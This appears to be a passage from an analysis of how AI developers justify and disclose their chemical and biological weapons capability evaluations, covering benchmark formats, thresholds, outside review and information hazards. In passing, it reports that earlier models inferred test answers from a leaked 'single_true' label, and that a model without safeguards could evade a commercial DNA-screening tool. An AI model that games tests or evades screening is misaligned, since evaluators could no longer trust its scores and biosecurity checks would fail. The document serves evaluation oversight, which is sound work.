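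Reed and colleagues point out that a reader cannot tell whether the questions required the model to retrieve facts or to reason and plan. It is also unclear whether the questions were precise, with clear criteria for success, or open-ended, and whether a good answer was a general summary or a detailed technical one. A model that recalls facts well but plans badly could perform very differently on these versions of the test.

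Omitting which steps the questions covered matters as much as omitting their format. Suppose the 33 questions covered four steps, with eight or nine questions on each. A score of 17 could mean that the model beat the experts on every question about two steps and none about the other two, or on about half the questions about each step. In the first case, the model might have removed a bottleneck completely, but a reader who saw only the total couldn't tell.

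Lack of space does not explain the omission, since the Claude 4 report runs to 122 pages, 36 of them on frontier risks, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). Reed and colleagues suspect that companies worried about revealing sensitive information or about questions leaking into the training data of later models. They reply that a developer can black out the most sensitive details, as OpenAI had done in an earlier study, and that publishing one question spoils far less of a test than publishing all of it.

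The complaint predates 2025. *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear*, a forum post about the earlier o1-preview model, asked whether each of OpenAI's tests was clearly easier than helping a novice, so that a model's failure would rule out such help. The post left the difficulty of the tacit-knowledge test unresolved because neither OpenAI nor Gryphon Scientific had shared any example questions.

### How a change of format hid a difference between models

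All three companies used versions of VCT, SecureBio's virology troubleshooting test, but reported it so differently that readers could hardly compare the results.

| Report | Format | Human comparison | What the developer reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Choose the one correct answer | 40% on average | All models tested, including the older GPT-4o, beat the human average |
| Claude Opus 4 | Choose every correct answer and no wrong one | 22.1% for experts | The test was saturated, since an earlier Claude model had already passed the threshold |
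| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Choose the one correct answer | None | Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than earlier Gemini models |

OpenAI's version of the virology troubleshooting test showed no difference between o3 and the older o1, which both scored 59%. When SecureBio tested both models in its recommended format, which requires every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. On a test of about 320 questions, chance would rarely produce a gap that large between equally good models.

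Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier format may have been saturated. Both models scored only 59% on it, so if it was saturated, something other than a lack of knowledge, perhaps ambiguous options, must have kept them from scoring higher. The two versions also had slightly different sets of questions, which could explain part of the discrepancy.

The scoring rule offers another explanation, because the recommended format magnifies small gains. If each question is treated as six independent statements, as in the earlier simplification, scores of 35% and 44% correspond to judging about 84% and 87% of the statements correctly. That three-point gain in accuracy could easily fail to show up in the single-answer format, where a model only has to pick the option it rates most likely.

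The tie at 59% therefore hid a real difference, though perhaps a smaller one than the nine-point gap suggests. A developer that described how the actor would use the model could explain which format fits better. The o3 report stated which format OpenAI had used, but OpenAI could not have discussed departing from SecureBio's recommendation, which was published later. OpenAI did clearly explain its change to ProtocolQA, and Reed and colleagues praise that entry.

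Google DeepMind's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that the model had improved but not how skilled it was. Reed and colleagues redrew the report's chart with human expert scores from other publications. Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. A reader of the new chart would probably be more concerned about the model than a reader of the original.

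However, one of the added baselines is not a fair comparison, as Reed and colleagues note beneath the chart. Gemini took VCT in the single-answer format, but the expert score of 22.1% comes from a harder format. OpenAI reports a human average of 40% for the single-answer format, so the new chart makes Gemini look stronger on that test than it should. The researchers might have avoided this if Google DeepMind had published a human baseline for the single-answer format.

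Google DeepMind gave labeled confidence intervals for its VCT results but left out human scores. OpenAI and Anthropic included human scores but did not label confidence intervals. Reed and colleagues call such gaps "low hanging fruit" because a developer can often fill them by summarizing a few facts from the paper that introduced the benchmark. Explaining why a test represents a step in a misuse pathway takes more work, since that paper may not discuss a weapons threat.

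### Developers that disclose little or nothing

Three reports from one spring cannot represent the industry, and Reed and colleagues recommend repeating the exercise on later releases. They have the impression that reports have become more detailed over time. The Future of Life Institute's safety indexes cover more companies in less depth. The table compares what the institute recorded about chemical and biological tests in its winter 2025 index and in its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. The two editions covered different models from most of the companies.

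| Developer | Winter 2025 | July 2026 | Risk-assessment grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Tests grouped under two capability thresholds | Separate tests for known and novel weapons | C+ |
| OpenAI | Several tests, one covering all five stages | Results compared with score thresholds set in advance | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Multiple-choice tests and open-ended questions | Questions written for particular kinds of attacker | C+ |
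| Meta | Mention of expert-designed tests, with no scope or methods | Results related to threat scenarios | D+ |
| xAI | Four sets of questions, no risk level | Tests in five areas, no risk level | D- |
| Z.ai | Only that it tested the version it released | The same | F |
| Alibaba | Nothing | Nothing | F |
| DeepSeek | Nothing | Nothing | F |
| Mistral | Not included | Nothing | F |

The grades don't measure threat relevance, because a panel of experts gave each company one grade for everything it does to assess risk, including tests for cyberattacks, trials with human participants and rewards for people who find flaws. The institute set no fixed weights for these. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind could therefore get the same grade while explaining their biology benchmarks very differently.

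The Future of Life Institute's records of individual tests can be unreliable too. In winter 2025, the institute recorded that the Gemini 2.5 Pro report included human and expert baselines for its chemical and biological tests, but Reed and colleagues found no human comparison for those benchmarks. Google DeepMind may have updated the report between the two readings, or one of the readings may be wrong.

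Meta's reporting changed the most between the two editions. Its Llama 4 report mentioned tests of whether the model could help someone plan or carry out an attack, but not what the tests covered or how Meta ran them. Meta later concluded that it could not rule out that Muse Spark, a 2026 model, would contribute substantially to one or more of its threat scenarios if released without safeguards. This gives readers a specific conclusion to check against the tests, which the Llama 4 report did not.

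Google DeepMind also moved closer to describing a threat. For its newer models, specialists designed attack scenarios, divided them by stage and compared the model's help with what the web provides. But the report on Gemini 3.1 Pro referred readers to a separate report on Gemini 3 Pro for the details, so a grader who strictly applied STREAM's single-document rule would have to ignore much of this improvement.

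DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral published no scores from biological or chemical evaluations. Z.ai stated that it had released the same version it tested, but this is of little use because it did not describe the tests. The Future of Life Institute cautions that it often cannot distinguish poor transparency from poor practice, so these companies may have done testing that they did not publish.

The law gives the three Chinese companies little reason to publish. According to the institute, no binding national rule in China explicitly addresses frontier AI risks or defines how to assess them. A draft standard from Shanghai lists help with biological or chemical weapons as a dangerous capability of large models, but its more specific testing requirements concern cyberattacks. Mistral is European, so the EU's AI Office may know more about its tests than the public does.

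According to the institute, state laws in California, New York and Illinois, some not yet in force, require large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results when they release a new model. These laws could make it harder for xAI to leave out a risk level. But a developer could still summarize its assessment and results without explaining why a benchmark represents a step in a misuse pathway.

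## How do reports justify tests for novel weapons and expert users?

In June 2025, OpenAI expected some successors to its o3 model to reach the High level in biology (Fortune, 2025). The company's main worry was "novice uplift", meaning help for people with little scientific knowledge. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said AI was not yet creating wholly new biological threats.

OpenAI and Anthropic now treat their leading models as able to help novices with known agents and apply the matching safeguards, so another high score on laboratory troubleshooting changes little. The open question in their 2026 reports is whether a model could help trained people make a weapon that nobody has made before, a capability that Anthropic calls CB-2 and OpenAI includes under Critical.

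Tests for this threat are harder to justify because nobody can list its steps with confidence. For a known agent, past weapons programs and published science show roughly what an actor must do, and test designers can ask experienced people where beginners fail. A novel weapon has no such record. Anthropic expects developing one to involve all the bottlenecks of a known weapon, plus others that would emerge during research. OpenAI hypothesizes that the bottlenecks include creative ideation and the design of a new pathogen. A developer must therefore argue both that a test measures a certain skill and that lacking this skill would stop a team nobody has observed.

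Google DeepMind's policy has a single threshold that does not distinguish novel weapons from known ones, so a test of expert-level design has no threshold of its own.

### Replacing a specialist or speeding one up

CB-2 concerns whether a model can replace scarce specialists. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". It thought the model could probably speed up expert teams working on novel biological weapons and materially improve their chances of success. It also thought the model might already be able to replace a world-class expert in a few areas.

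A model can add a lot of risk without fully replacing a specialist. Suppose, with invented figures, that a team with a specialist has a 10% chance of success and a team without one has a 1% chance. A model that raises the second team's chance to 4% makes it four times as likely to succeed, though still less likely than the team with a specialist. The same model might also raise the first team's chance to 20%. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August assessment, Mowshowitz accepts a model replacing a specialist as a reasonable main scenario but worries about considering only that scenario.

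Anthropic added safeguards without waiting for the threshold to be met. It gave Fable 5, the general-use version of the model, new filters that restrict advanced biology research, and let only vetted users access the unfiltered abilities. It kept the same biological safeguards for version 5.1. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a similar division for the November models. Because these safeguards don't depend on CB-2 alone, its wording matters less for these releases, but it still determines what the tests have to show.

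The strongest single sign of CB-2 capability came from a planning exercise with a beneficial goal. Anthropic paired six biologists, three of them specialists in plant disease, with experts in using language models and gave each pair 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop against a hypothetical engineered disease. Two of the three pairs without a specialist outperformed all three specialist pairs on scientific quality and feasibility. Anthropic took this to suggest that access to Mythos 5 had cancelled out the specialists' advantage.

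This exercise matches the CB-2 question better than any quiz could, because it compares people who have the scarce expertise with people who don't. But every pair had the model, so the exercise did not measure how large the specialists' advantage would have been without it. There were also only six pairs. If all were equally good and luck determined their ranking, generalists would still take the top two places one time in five. The graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI, about 36 times as long as the two days the pairs had. Their guesses are evidence that the model speeds up planning, but they don't show whether it can substitute for scarce expertise.

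Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1, using two specialist pairs and three generalist pairs. The specialists scored slightly higher overall, but the graders could not reliably tell their plans from the generalists', and one generalist pair outscored a specialist pair on every measure. The specialists noticed a drawback of combining certain resistance genes, which the model had not flagged. The signal was therefore slightly weaker than in the earlier exercise, even though the model was slightly more capable. This often happens with only five or six pairs.

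For chemical weapons, Anthropic compared seven PhD chemists who used Mythos 5 with three who used only the internet, and reported significant uplift. The planned attacks were plausible on paper, but the model could not overcome the problems of scaling up, and nobody had checked the physics. With three people in the comparison group, one unusually good or bad chemist could greatly change the result. All of the company's automated CB-2 tests are biological, so its judgment about novel chemical weapons rests on small human exercises like this one.

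### Can sequence design stand in for weapon design?

Anthropic uses two automated tests for CB-2, both built with Dyno Therapeutics. In the RNA task, the sequence-design problem described earlier, the model receives a set of RNA sequences, each with a number from an undisclosed laboratory measurement. It predicts the numbers for other sequences and then designs new sequences that it expects to score highly. Anthropic's stated reason for the test is that sequence design is part of many threat pathways, so a model that got better at it would raise risk in all of them.

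That is a reason to watch the skill, but it does not show that the skill is scarce. About 14 of the 57 human participants scored above the lower threshold, and a team with millions of dollars could hire one of them. The upper threshold, the best participant's score, is closer to what CB-2 describes. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 passed the lower threshold and that one of its eight attempts scored higher than the best participant on prediction.

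A team with a laboratory could make the designs from all eight attempts and keep whichever worked, so the best design may be a better measure of the model's help to that team than the average.

The other test concerns the shell of a harmless virus that doctors use to deliver gene therapy. OpenAI has its own version, also from Dyno, but the two companies treat the test very differently.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
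|---|---|---|
| What the model receives | 1,000 unpublished variants of the shell, without measured examples | 5,000 measured variants, then 1,100 to predict |
| What it predicts | Whether each variant will assemble | How well each variant will package its contents |
| Threshold | Beat ESM-2, a freely available protein model, by reasoning alone | A rank correlation of 0.600, against 0.288 for ESM-2 |
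| Result | Every model tested from Claude Sonnet 4.6 onward beats ESM-2 | GPT-6 Astra scores 0.528, below the threshold |

Claude models passed and Astra failed, but this doesn't show that Claude is better at this work, because the tests gave the models different resources. Astra had 5,000 measured variants to learn from and data from a protein model, while Anthropic's threshold applies to a model that has neither. Astra's score therefore doesn't show whether it would pass Anthropic's test. Anthropic's threshold is meant to mark a "notable" capability, while OpenAI's is meant to indicate one that might be Critical. Anthropic's threshold has a clear meaning because a team could already use ESM-2, and a better model would add something. OpenAI bases its 0.600 threshold on guidance from internal and external experts, which gives outsiders little to examine.

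Anthropic also gave some models a training set that could mislead them because it came from a different type of the virus. Several earlier models did worse with it than without it, while Mythos 5's performance remained stable. Anthropic took this as a sign of better judgment about which data to trust and counted it among its strongest evidence for CB-2. When Mythos 5.1 then did slightly worse than Claude Opus 5 with this training set, Anthropic studied the models' reasoning and concluded that the drop did not show a loss of relevant capability. Both readings are plausible and err on the side of caution, but together they mean that Anthropic counted a better result as evidence of capability without counting a worse one as evidence against it.

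OpenAI introduced three more design tests with GPT-6 Astra, all based on unpublished laboratory data. Each score in the table is the better of two, one from Astra and one from a version trained not to refuse.

| What the model predicts | Threshold | Astra | Limit that OpenAI admits |
|---|---|---|---|
| How single changes affect the function of a human protein | 0.60 | 0.40 | The protein is not a threat, and the task is narrower than open-ended design |
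| How well viral proteins let a virus enter animal cells | 0.75 | 0.45 | It covers only existing proteins, with no new mutations |
| Which mutations appear as a virus of bacteria evolves | 9.40 (lower is better) | 12.58 | The virus does not infect people |

OpenAI concedes that these thresholds are hard to set. It relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, plus a statistical baseline for the evolution task. None of the thresholds is the score of a person who attempted the task. That matters most for the protein test, where the score is the share of variation in the measurements that the model explains. If much of that variation is random error, even a perfect understanding of the protein would not bring the score close to 1, and the 0.60 threshold could be much harder to reach than it looks.

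OpenAI argues that a low score on the protein test is informative. The model receives measurements for about half of the mutations and predicts the rest, which is easier than designing something new, so failure may indicate limited Critical capability. This is the argument for a rule-out threshold, and it is sound if a dangerous designer would need this kind of prediction.

OpenAI then concludes that Astra need not be treated as Critical, because it stayed below the threshold on all four tests. The results support this conclusion better for the route to Critical in which a model completes the whole engineering cycle by itself than for the one in which it helps an expert. A model working alone has to make the predictions these tests measure, unless it can find another way to choose designs, but an expert could make them with other software and use the model for something else. The tests also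 don't measure ideation, the other bottleneck OpenAI names.

SecureBio's external tests fill part of this gap. According to OpenAI, the two versions of Astra were the first models in SecureBio's tests to generate designable proteins within its limits on time and computing. The task required the models to produce something instead of forecasting a measurement, but the result does not show that Astra could design a weapon.

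### Two tests that OpenAI dropped

OpenAI also reported two older design tests for the last time and explained why it was retiring them. In one, the model had to find which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target. Exactly one always did, but the model was not supposed to know that. OpenAI found that some earlier versions of the model had inferred it from a label in the test software containing the words "single_true".

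If credit required naming exactly the right set of proteins, the leak could have raised the success rate of blind guessing from about 3% (1 in 31 possible sets) to 20%, because a guesser would know that only one protein was correct. Astra scored zero, so the leak evidently did not help the final model. The threshold was 30%, but a score of 20% from another model could have looked like real progress.

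The other test asked models to design DNA that would bind strongly to certain proteins. Astra's designs beat those from a free design program 11% of the time, far below the threshold of 90%. Another AI model scored the binding, and OpenAI expected that, as models improved, it would become harder to tell a better design from one that exploited errors in the scoring model. OpenAI now prefers tests that use laboratory measurements. Its remaining design tests have more trustworthy answers, but they are further from the task of concern because the model doesn't write new sequences in them.

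Explanations like these are more useful than a low score alone. OpenAI had used both tests to help judge whether earlier models were Critical, so the explanations show readers which conclusions from earlier reports they should now doubt.

### Can anyone measure ideas and judgment?

Anthropic's decisions depend mainly on abilities that its automated tests barely measure. In version 5.1, Anthropic again found the poor ideation and strategic judgment that had kept Mythos 5 below CB-2, and reported two more weaknesses. The model almost never invented citations, but it sometimes misrepresented a real paper's findings in ways that only someone who knew the field would notice. It also produced experimental plans that ignored limits on space and staff.

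The evidence for these weaknesses comes from experts who tried to develop a catastrophic scenario with the model and then rated its help from 0 to 4. A score of 2 means the model saved an expert meaningful time, 3 that it resembled consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and 4 that it offered rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. A score of 4 closely matches CB-2, and Anthropic says no expert has yet given a model that score. Anthropic does not say how many scores of 4 would change its decision.

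The biologists' median score for Mythos 5.1 was 2. Of the three chemists, two compared it to a knowledgeable expert, which corresponds to 3, and one gave it 0. The model looks like a specialist consultant by the chemists' median score of 3, but like a helpful time-saver by their mean of 2. A panel this small could also miss rare but serious help. If one in five qualified chemists would rate the model as world-class, there is about a 51% chance (0.8³) that none of three would do so. With ten chemists, the chance falls to about 11%.

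The version of the model tested also complicates the ratings. Anthropic says in its summary that all the evaluations used the final version of Mythos 5.1, but in its detailed account it says that the red-teaming generally used an earlier version without safeguards, which may have had more pronounced weaknesses. Anthropic saw similar weaknesses in the final model, but says the difference modestly lowers its confidence. Those weaknesses are the reason the model stays below CB-2, so the report should make this caveat more prominent.

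OpenAI has started looking for scores that would measure the same abilities. Its report on GPT-6.2, which Turner quotes at length, describes EUREKA-Bench, which tests whether a model can invent methods in computational biology. The model writes a method for a prediction task, such as predicting how stable a protein is or what an enzyme does. One score measures the method's accuracy on results the model has not seen, and another measures its novelty. Using both is sensible because a model can easily produce strange ideas that don't work, or reach high accuracy by copying existing methods.

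But inventing a better algorithm is different from thinking of a new weapon. A model could invent good algorithms and still have poor biological ideas, or the reverse. OpenAI argues that creativity matters because it leads to dangers that are hard to foresee. If so, it is also hard to check in advance whether EUREKA-Bench rewards the right kind of creativity. Researchers could test the link by checking whether models that score well on the benchmark also impress the experts who red-team them.

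Bio-Probe comes closer to testing strategic judgment. The model reads about an experiment and a hypothesis, then estimates the probability that the experiment supported the hypothesis. OpenAI uses the test to explore whether a model could help researchers choose which hypotheses to test. For a team with limited time, avoiding experiments that will fail could be as useful as getting help with carrying experiments out. Anthropic's reviewers found Mythos 5.1 weak at this kind of judgment.

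According to Turner's excerpt, the test uses only 21 results, from seven academics. If each answer were scored as right or wrong, a model would need at least 15 correct to make chance an unlikely explanation, since random guessing would score that high about 4% of the time. Even a score of 15 could come from always predicting success, because researchers tend to test ideas they believe in and most of the 21 hypotheses may have been correct. A fair comparison would be with forecasts from biologists who had read the same descriptions.

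OpenAI also asked two leading experts in pandemic science to judge ideation directly. They used a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards and tried to draw out sensitive information and novel threats. They concluded that the model "shows weakness in our tests of open-ended biological threat ideation". OpenAI withheld the details because they could be dangerous.

This agrees with what Anthropic found in its own models, but the exercise tested a different kind of user from the one in OpenAI's Critical threshold. That threshold concerns a model that helps an expert, whereas the experts in the exercise used minimal, open-ended prompts to imitate someone without specialized knowledge who was looking for ideas. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 gave more help to chemists with more expertise and prompting skill. A model that produces few ideas of its own may still be useful to an expert who can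 steer it, so the verdict is better evidence about untrained users than about experts.

### The simulated laboratory

The GPT-6.2 report also includes a test related to the other route to Critical, which involves no human. In a simulation by Sequitur Research, the model designed the experiment, operated instruments, handled samples, recovered from mistakes and interpreted the data with no guidance after the start. The work would take several weeks in a real laboratory. According to a passage quoted by Turner, the simulation assumed an advanced, well-resourced facility.

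That assumption makes the actor fairly clear, because few people outside a wealthy organization could use such a facility. The test also covers a long sequence of work, whereas each design test isolates one prediction. If a model failed partway through, evaluators would see where the obstacle is.

OpenAI does not yet have a threshold for a concerning result. Admitting this is better than choosing an arbitrary number, but OpenAI could base a threshold on its own definition of Critical, which refers to completing the full engineering or synthesis cycle. It could state in advance how often the model would have to finish the simulated workflow without help before the result counted as a warning. It would also have to say how well success in a simulation predicts success with real equipment, which only a laboratory trial could establish.

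### How do the tests meet the threat-relevance criteria?

The reports describe the first six tests in this section in enough detail to compare them with STREAM's three threat-relevance criteria. The grades below follow a literal reading of the standard, and another grader might differ by half a point on some of them.

| Test | Threat and capability | Meaning of the scores | Sample item |
|---|---|---|---|
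| Anthropic, RNA design | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Anthropic, virus shell | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| OpenAI, virus shell | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| OpenAI, protein function | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| OpenAI, cell entry | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| OpenAI, viral evolution | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

The first column is much better than it would be for most tests in the 2025 reports. For each of its tests, Anthropic names the threat model, explains how the test relates to it and calls success "necessary but insufficient". OpenAI explains why three of its proxies are less dangerous than the real task, but its entry for the virus shell has no comparable caveat.

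Both companies give thresholds for their scores but only partly explain them. Anthropic calls a score above its threshold notable but does not say how much it should count toward a CB-2 finding. It reuses its RNA task thresholds from earlier reports, which guards against adjusting them after a new result. OpenAI calls its thresholds preliminary and does not say whether it set them before it saw Astra's scores.

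None of the six entries includes a sample item, and Reed and colleagues found the same omission in all three reports from 2025. Publishing one harmless protein variant, with its measured value and the model's prediction, would help biologists judge how hard the task is while revealing very little.

The GPT-6.2 tests would do less well on the first two criteria. The passage on Bio-Probe that Turner quotes mentions researchers but no attacker, and the link for EUREKA-Bench is presented as conjecture. Calling a test exploratory warns readers not to rely on it, which is close to STREAM's exemption for tests that play no part in the assessment. OpenAI could say whether any result on these tests would have affected its decision.

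The high marks in the first column also hide a weakness in the standard, since nearly any test of molecular design could receive them on the grounds that design is useful in many pathways. A stronger justification would explain why a well-funded team could not get the same help elsewhere. Neither company gives one for a specific automated test.

### An outside review of Mythos 5.1

In September 2026, an outside group reviewed the published evidence on Mythos 5.1 and agreed that the model probably does not cross CB-2. But the reviewers thought Anthropic had relied far too much on subjective ratings from perhaps fewer than ten people, with only three for chemical weapons, to reach that conclusion. They also found no new automated CB-2 test since late May, and expected slow human evaluations to become impractical as models improved faster.

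The reviewers' more technical concern was that the model may have had too few resources on the RNA task. It could use one million tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes), which cost about $50 at Anthropic's prices. They put a suitable scientist's pay at $150 to $250 an hour and estimated that the human participants had received two to ten times the model's resources. Two to three hours at that rate costs $300 to $750, six to fifteen times the cost of the tokens. The reviewers' estimate may be lower because it allows for the model's computing hardware.

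Matching the budgets would make the comparison with people fairer, but it would still not represent the threat, because a team with millions of dollars would not stop after spending $50. Anthropic ran a version with two million tokens, 24 hours and eight earlier attempts to learn from, and Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure. The extra budget and the earlier attempts changed together, so nobody can tell which helped, but the result still supports the reviewers' request for a curve of score against spending. If the score were still rising at the largest budget tested, a result below the threshold would do little to rule out the model crossing it with more spending.

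The lack of an independent check troubled the reviewers most. Anthropic had let outside organizations examine other risks, such as the model's ability to act autonomously, but it published no outside assessment of the chemical and biological evidence. The consultancy Frontier Design Group worked with Anthropic on the crop exercise, and independent experts graded the plans, but neither the consultancy nor the experts published a judgment on whether the model had reached CB-2. OpenAI's report on Astra includes SecureBio's results, although these do not replace an outside judgment on the threshold either.

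Anthropic concedes part of the criticism in its report, saying that time-limited automated tests may miss improvements in general research ability and that it is working to close the gap between the version its red-teamers used and the final model. More experts would make the ratings less variable, but access to the evidence behind them would still be needed. The reviewers suggested letting a third party see all the non-public data and ask questions, as SecureBio did for one of Anthropic's earlier risk reports. Someone with that access could find out why one chemist gave the model a 0 when two others compared it to a knowledgeable expert.

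## How much of the threat model can safely be published?

The outside reviewers of Mythos 5.1 wanted a third party to see the evidence that Anthropic had kept private. Anthropic could not safely publish all of it, because the details that best explain a score may also be useful to an attacker. If a developer writes that novices usually fail at a certain step and that its model now does well there, readers can interpret the score, but a novice also learns that the model can help with that step. Biosecurity specialists call the risk of harm from publishing true information an information hazard. They also worry about attention hazards, in which publicity about a kind of misuse gives someone the idea of trying it.

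Publishing a threat model helps attackers only if they could not easily have found the information elsewhere. In the earlier example, the three steps of a pathway had chances of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1. If an actor has time to get a model's help with only one step, help at either easy step raises the overall chance of success to 0.045, and help at the bottleneck raises it to 0.125. An actor who picks a step at random has an average chance of about 0.072, so knowing the bottleneck makes success 1.7 times as likely. But someone who can ask a chatbot about all three steps in an afternoon gains nothing from knowing which is hardest. The information is most useful when attempts are slow and expensive and the bottleneck is not common knowledge, which is more often true of novel weapons than of known ones.

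### The industry's three tiers

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* reflects early thinking among its member companies about who should see what.

| Tier | Who sees the information | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The public | Research question, general field, type of test, models tested, main findings, limitations, and a sample question with hazardous details removed |
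| 2 | Trusted networks, such as government agencies, other developers and vetted researchers | Fully specified threat models, detailed methods, detailed interpretation of results, techniques for improving the model's performance |
| 3 | Those responsible for safeguarding the model | Specific vulnerabilities, training data, private datasets |

The second tier includes fully specified threat models, and for the gravest threats the Forum would keep these mostly private even among trusted contacts. It also includes detailed explanations of what a score on a harmless proxy task implies about a dangerous one. Much of the link between score and threat would therefore not be public, although the Forum allows developers to publish some of it in general terms.

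The Forum doesn't define "fully specified", but the term presumably covers more than an actor, a kind of weapon and a form of help, since the Forum's members already publish those in their safety policies. Anthropic also included a section on the threat model for novel weapons in the public version of one of its Risk Reports, which are periodic accounts of the dangers its models pose. Its safety policy has a different plan for more specific material, which is to identify the most concerning pathways and share them with policymakers if a model crosses the CB-2 threshold.

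For many items, the disclosure tier can depend on the evaluation result. Developers should normally name the model they tested, for example, but not if the result reveals a weakness that attackers could exploit. According to the Frontier Model Forum, some experts want more openness when a developer claims a model lacks a capability, because outsiders need to check the claim and there is less to misuse. When a model has crossed a threshold, the developer may publish little beyond the overall level of risk.

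If developers explain low scores fully and high scores briefly, a brief entry becomes a sign that the model scored high, and attackers can notice that as easily as regulators can. Developers could avoid this by deciding before the test which items they will publish regardless of the result.

The Forum's advice also conflicts with itself in the case of Mythos 5.1. Anthropic claims that the model lacks the CB-2 capability, which is a reason to be more open about the evidence. But CB-2 concerns novel weapons that could do as much harm as COVID-19, and the Forum would keep threat models of that severity mostly private. It does not explain which consideration should prevail.

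### What STREAM would make public

STREAM requires a public description of the actor, the misuse vector and the capability, with a brief reason for using each test. To avoid creating a security risk, McCaslin and colleagues consulted biosecurity experts and people familiar with companies' testing. They then changed or removed criteria that these reviewers considered sensitive.

Their examples of information hazards are detailed instructions for acquiring a weapon, detailed help with critical parts of an attack, and detailed facts about particular pathogens that are not widely known. In each case the danger comes from the detail. By that standard, a developer can usually state that a step is difficult, as long as it does not explain how to complete the step.

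Under both positions, a developer would publish a sample question with the sensitive parts removed, and a two-sentence justification for a test could satisfy STREAM without giving the detailed interpretation that the Forum restricts. The positions diverge when a developer cannot justify a test without revealing a little-known bottleneck. STREAM then lets the developer withhold the details without losing credit if an independent party, such as a government AI institute, has seen them and makes a public statement about them, called an attestation.

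### Redacting questions and protecting tests

A redacted sample question should still show how hard the task is and what kind of help it calls for. If a question describes a failed procedure and asks for the cause, the developer can remove the material and the exact conditions without hiding how much of the failure an expert has described for the model or how graders award points. But a blacked-out name looks equally alarming whether it hides a common laboratory organism or a tightly controlled one, so the developer should state what kind of word it removed.

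Developers also keep questions private to prevent contamination. If a later model is trained on a question and its answer, it may answer correctly from memory, and its score will overstate its skill. On a test with 33 questions, publishing one can raise a later score by at most three percentage points, and the developer can prevent this by excluding that question from the score.

SecureBio has published the precautions it takes with its private tests. It withholds the solutions from developers and reports only summary statistics, so that a company cannot work out which tasks to train for. It adds canary strings, distinctive pieces of text that help reveal whether test material has leaked. It also keeps a holdout set of tasks that it never shares with anyone, and checks whether models do worse on those than on the rest.

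A small holdout set will reveal only a large leak. Suppose a test has 100 shared questions and 50 held-out ones of equal difficulty, and a model without leaked answers would get about 60% of either set right. Chance alone could then produce a gap of up to about 17 points between the model's scores on the two sets.

A test can also be partly public. OpenAI's GeneBench-Pro, a benchmark of research-level computational biology, has 129 problems. According to *Five Things* (2026), a biosecurity newsletter, OpenAI published 10 of them, gave 50 to the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis for independent scoring and kept the rest. Outsiders can judge the style of the problems from the 10 published ones and check OpenAI's scores against the firm's. The same division would work for a test of misuse if the developer redacted the public problems and the independent scorer were equipped to handle hazardous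 material.

### What an attestation has to say

The invented LabFix benchmark, which tests whether a model can explain failed laboratory procedures, can illustrate the difference between a useful attestation and an empty one. Suppose that the company withholds a list matching each procedure to part of a misuse pathway, and publishes this statement:

> An independent organization has reviewed the withheld details of LabFix.

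Readers cannot tell what the organization looked at, whether it agreed with the company, or whether it was free to disagree. A better statement would answer those questions:

> We read all 120 questions, the list matching them to the threat model, and the notes from the company's interviews with instructors. We agree that most questions cover a step where novices often fail, but about 20 concern procedures that this actor would not need. As the company says, the published sample is easier than most questions. The withheld list does not change our view of what the score means. The company paid our costs and could remove confidential information from this statement, but it could not change our findings. We did not run the test ourselves.

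This version reveals no procedure or bottleneck, but it lets readers discount the score for the 20 irrelevant questions. The final sentence matters because a reviewer who has read the questions may not know whether the company elicited the model's best performance.

The most important thing to state about redactions is probably whether the missing material would change a reader's conclusion. In its policy, Anthropic asks outside reviewers of its Risk Reports to describe the scope of the redactions and to say whether they accept the stated reasons and find the balance between secrecy and openness reasonable. Reviewers must also state whether any redaction is material to a point on which they disagree with the company. SecureBio goes further in its own reports and promises to state whether redactions materially affect its conclusions, even when nobody disagrees.

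Readers also need to know the terms of the review. METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI models, tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post. METR disclosed this at the top of the page. Readers who know about the approval requirement will take less reassurance from the absence of criticism, though the requirement does not show that OpenAI changed anything.

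### How outside review has worked

In mid-2026, a group including METR, SecureBio, GovAI and Epoch AI released AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations, through the AI Evaluator Forum. *Five Things* describes it as a checklist for showing that an evaluation had real independence, access and transparency. SecureBio helped write the standard and has published how it applies the main parts.

| Area of AEF-1 | SecureBio's practice |
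|---|---|
| Access and resources | Requests a version without safety training or filters as well as one close to release, and discloses if its access was insufficient |
| Conflicts of interest | Discloses any funding, and accepts none that depends on the results |
| Autonomy | Chooses its methods and controls the analysis and writing |
| Methods and results | Publishes the tests, settings, scores, model versions and period of access |
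| Sensitive information | Withholds hazardous or proprietary details, but does not let developers remove results to hide poor performance |

SecureBio decides what is hazardous by using the list of requests that its BioTIER test expects models to refuse, or by consulting people in universities, civil society and government. A rule set before the results come in makes it harder to label an embarrassing finding as dangerous. But SecureBio wrote the list, so the list is more of a check on developers than on SecureBio.

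SecureBio's recent assessments follow this practice. It disclosed that it had access to test versions of GPT-5.5 for eight days in April 2026, with OpenAI's biological content filters turned off. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI suggested ways to get the best performance from the model, but SecureBio kept control of its methods. In its public summary, SecureBio reported that a version without safeguards could get past a commercial tool for screening DNA orders, but that the approach would be inconvenient for an attacker in practice. It did not identify the tool or the approach, so readers learn the result and a limit on its relevance with little that would help an attacker.

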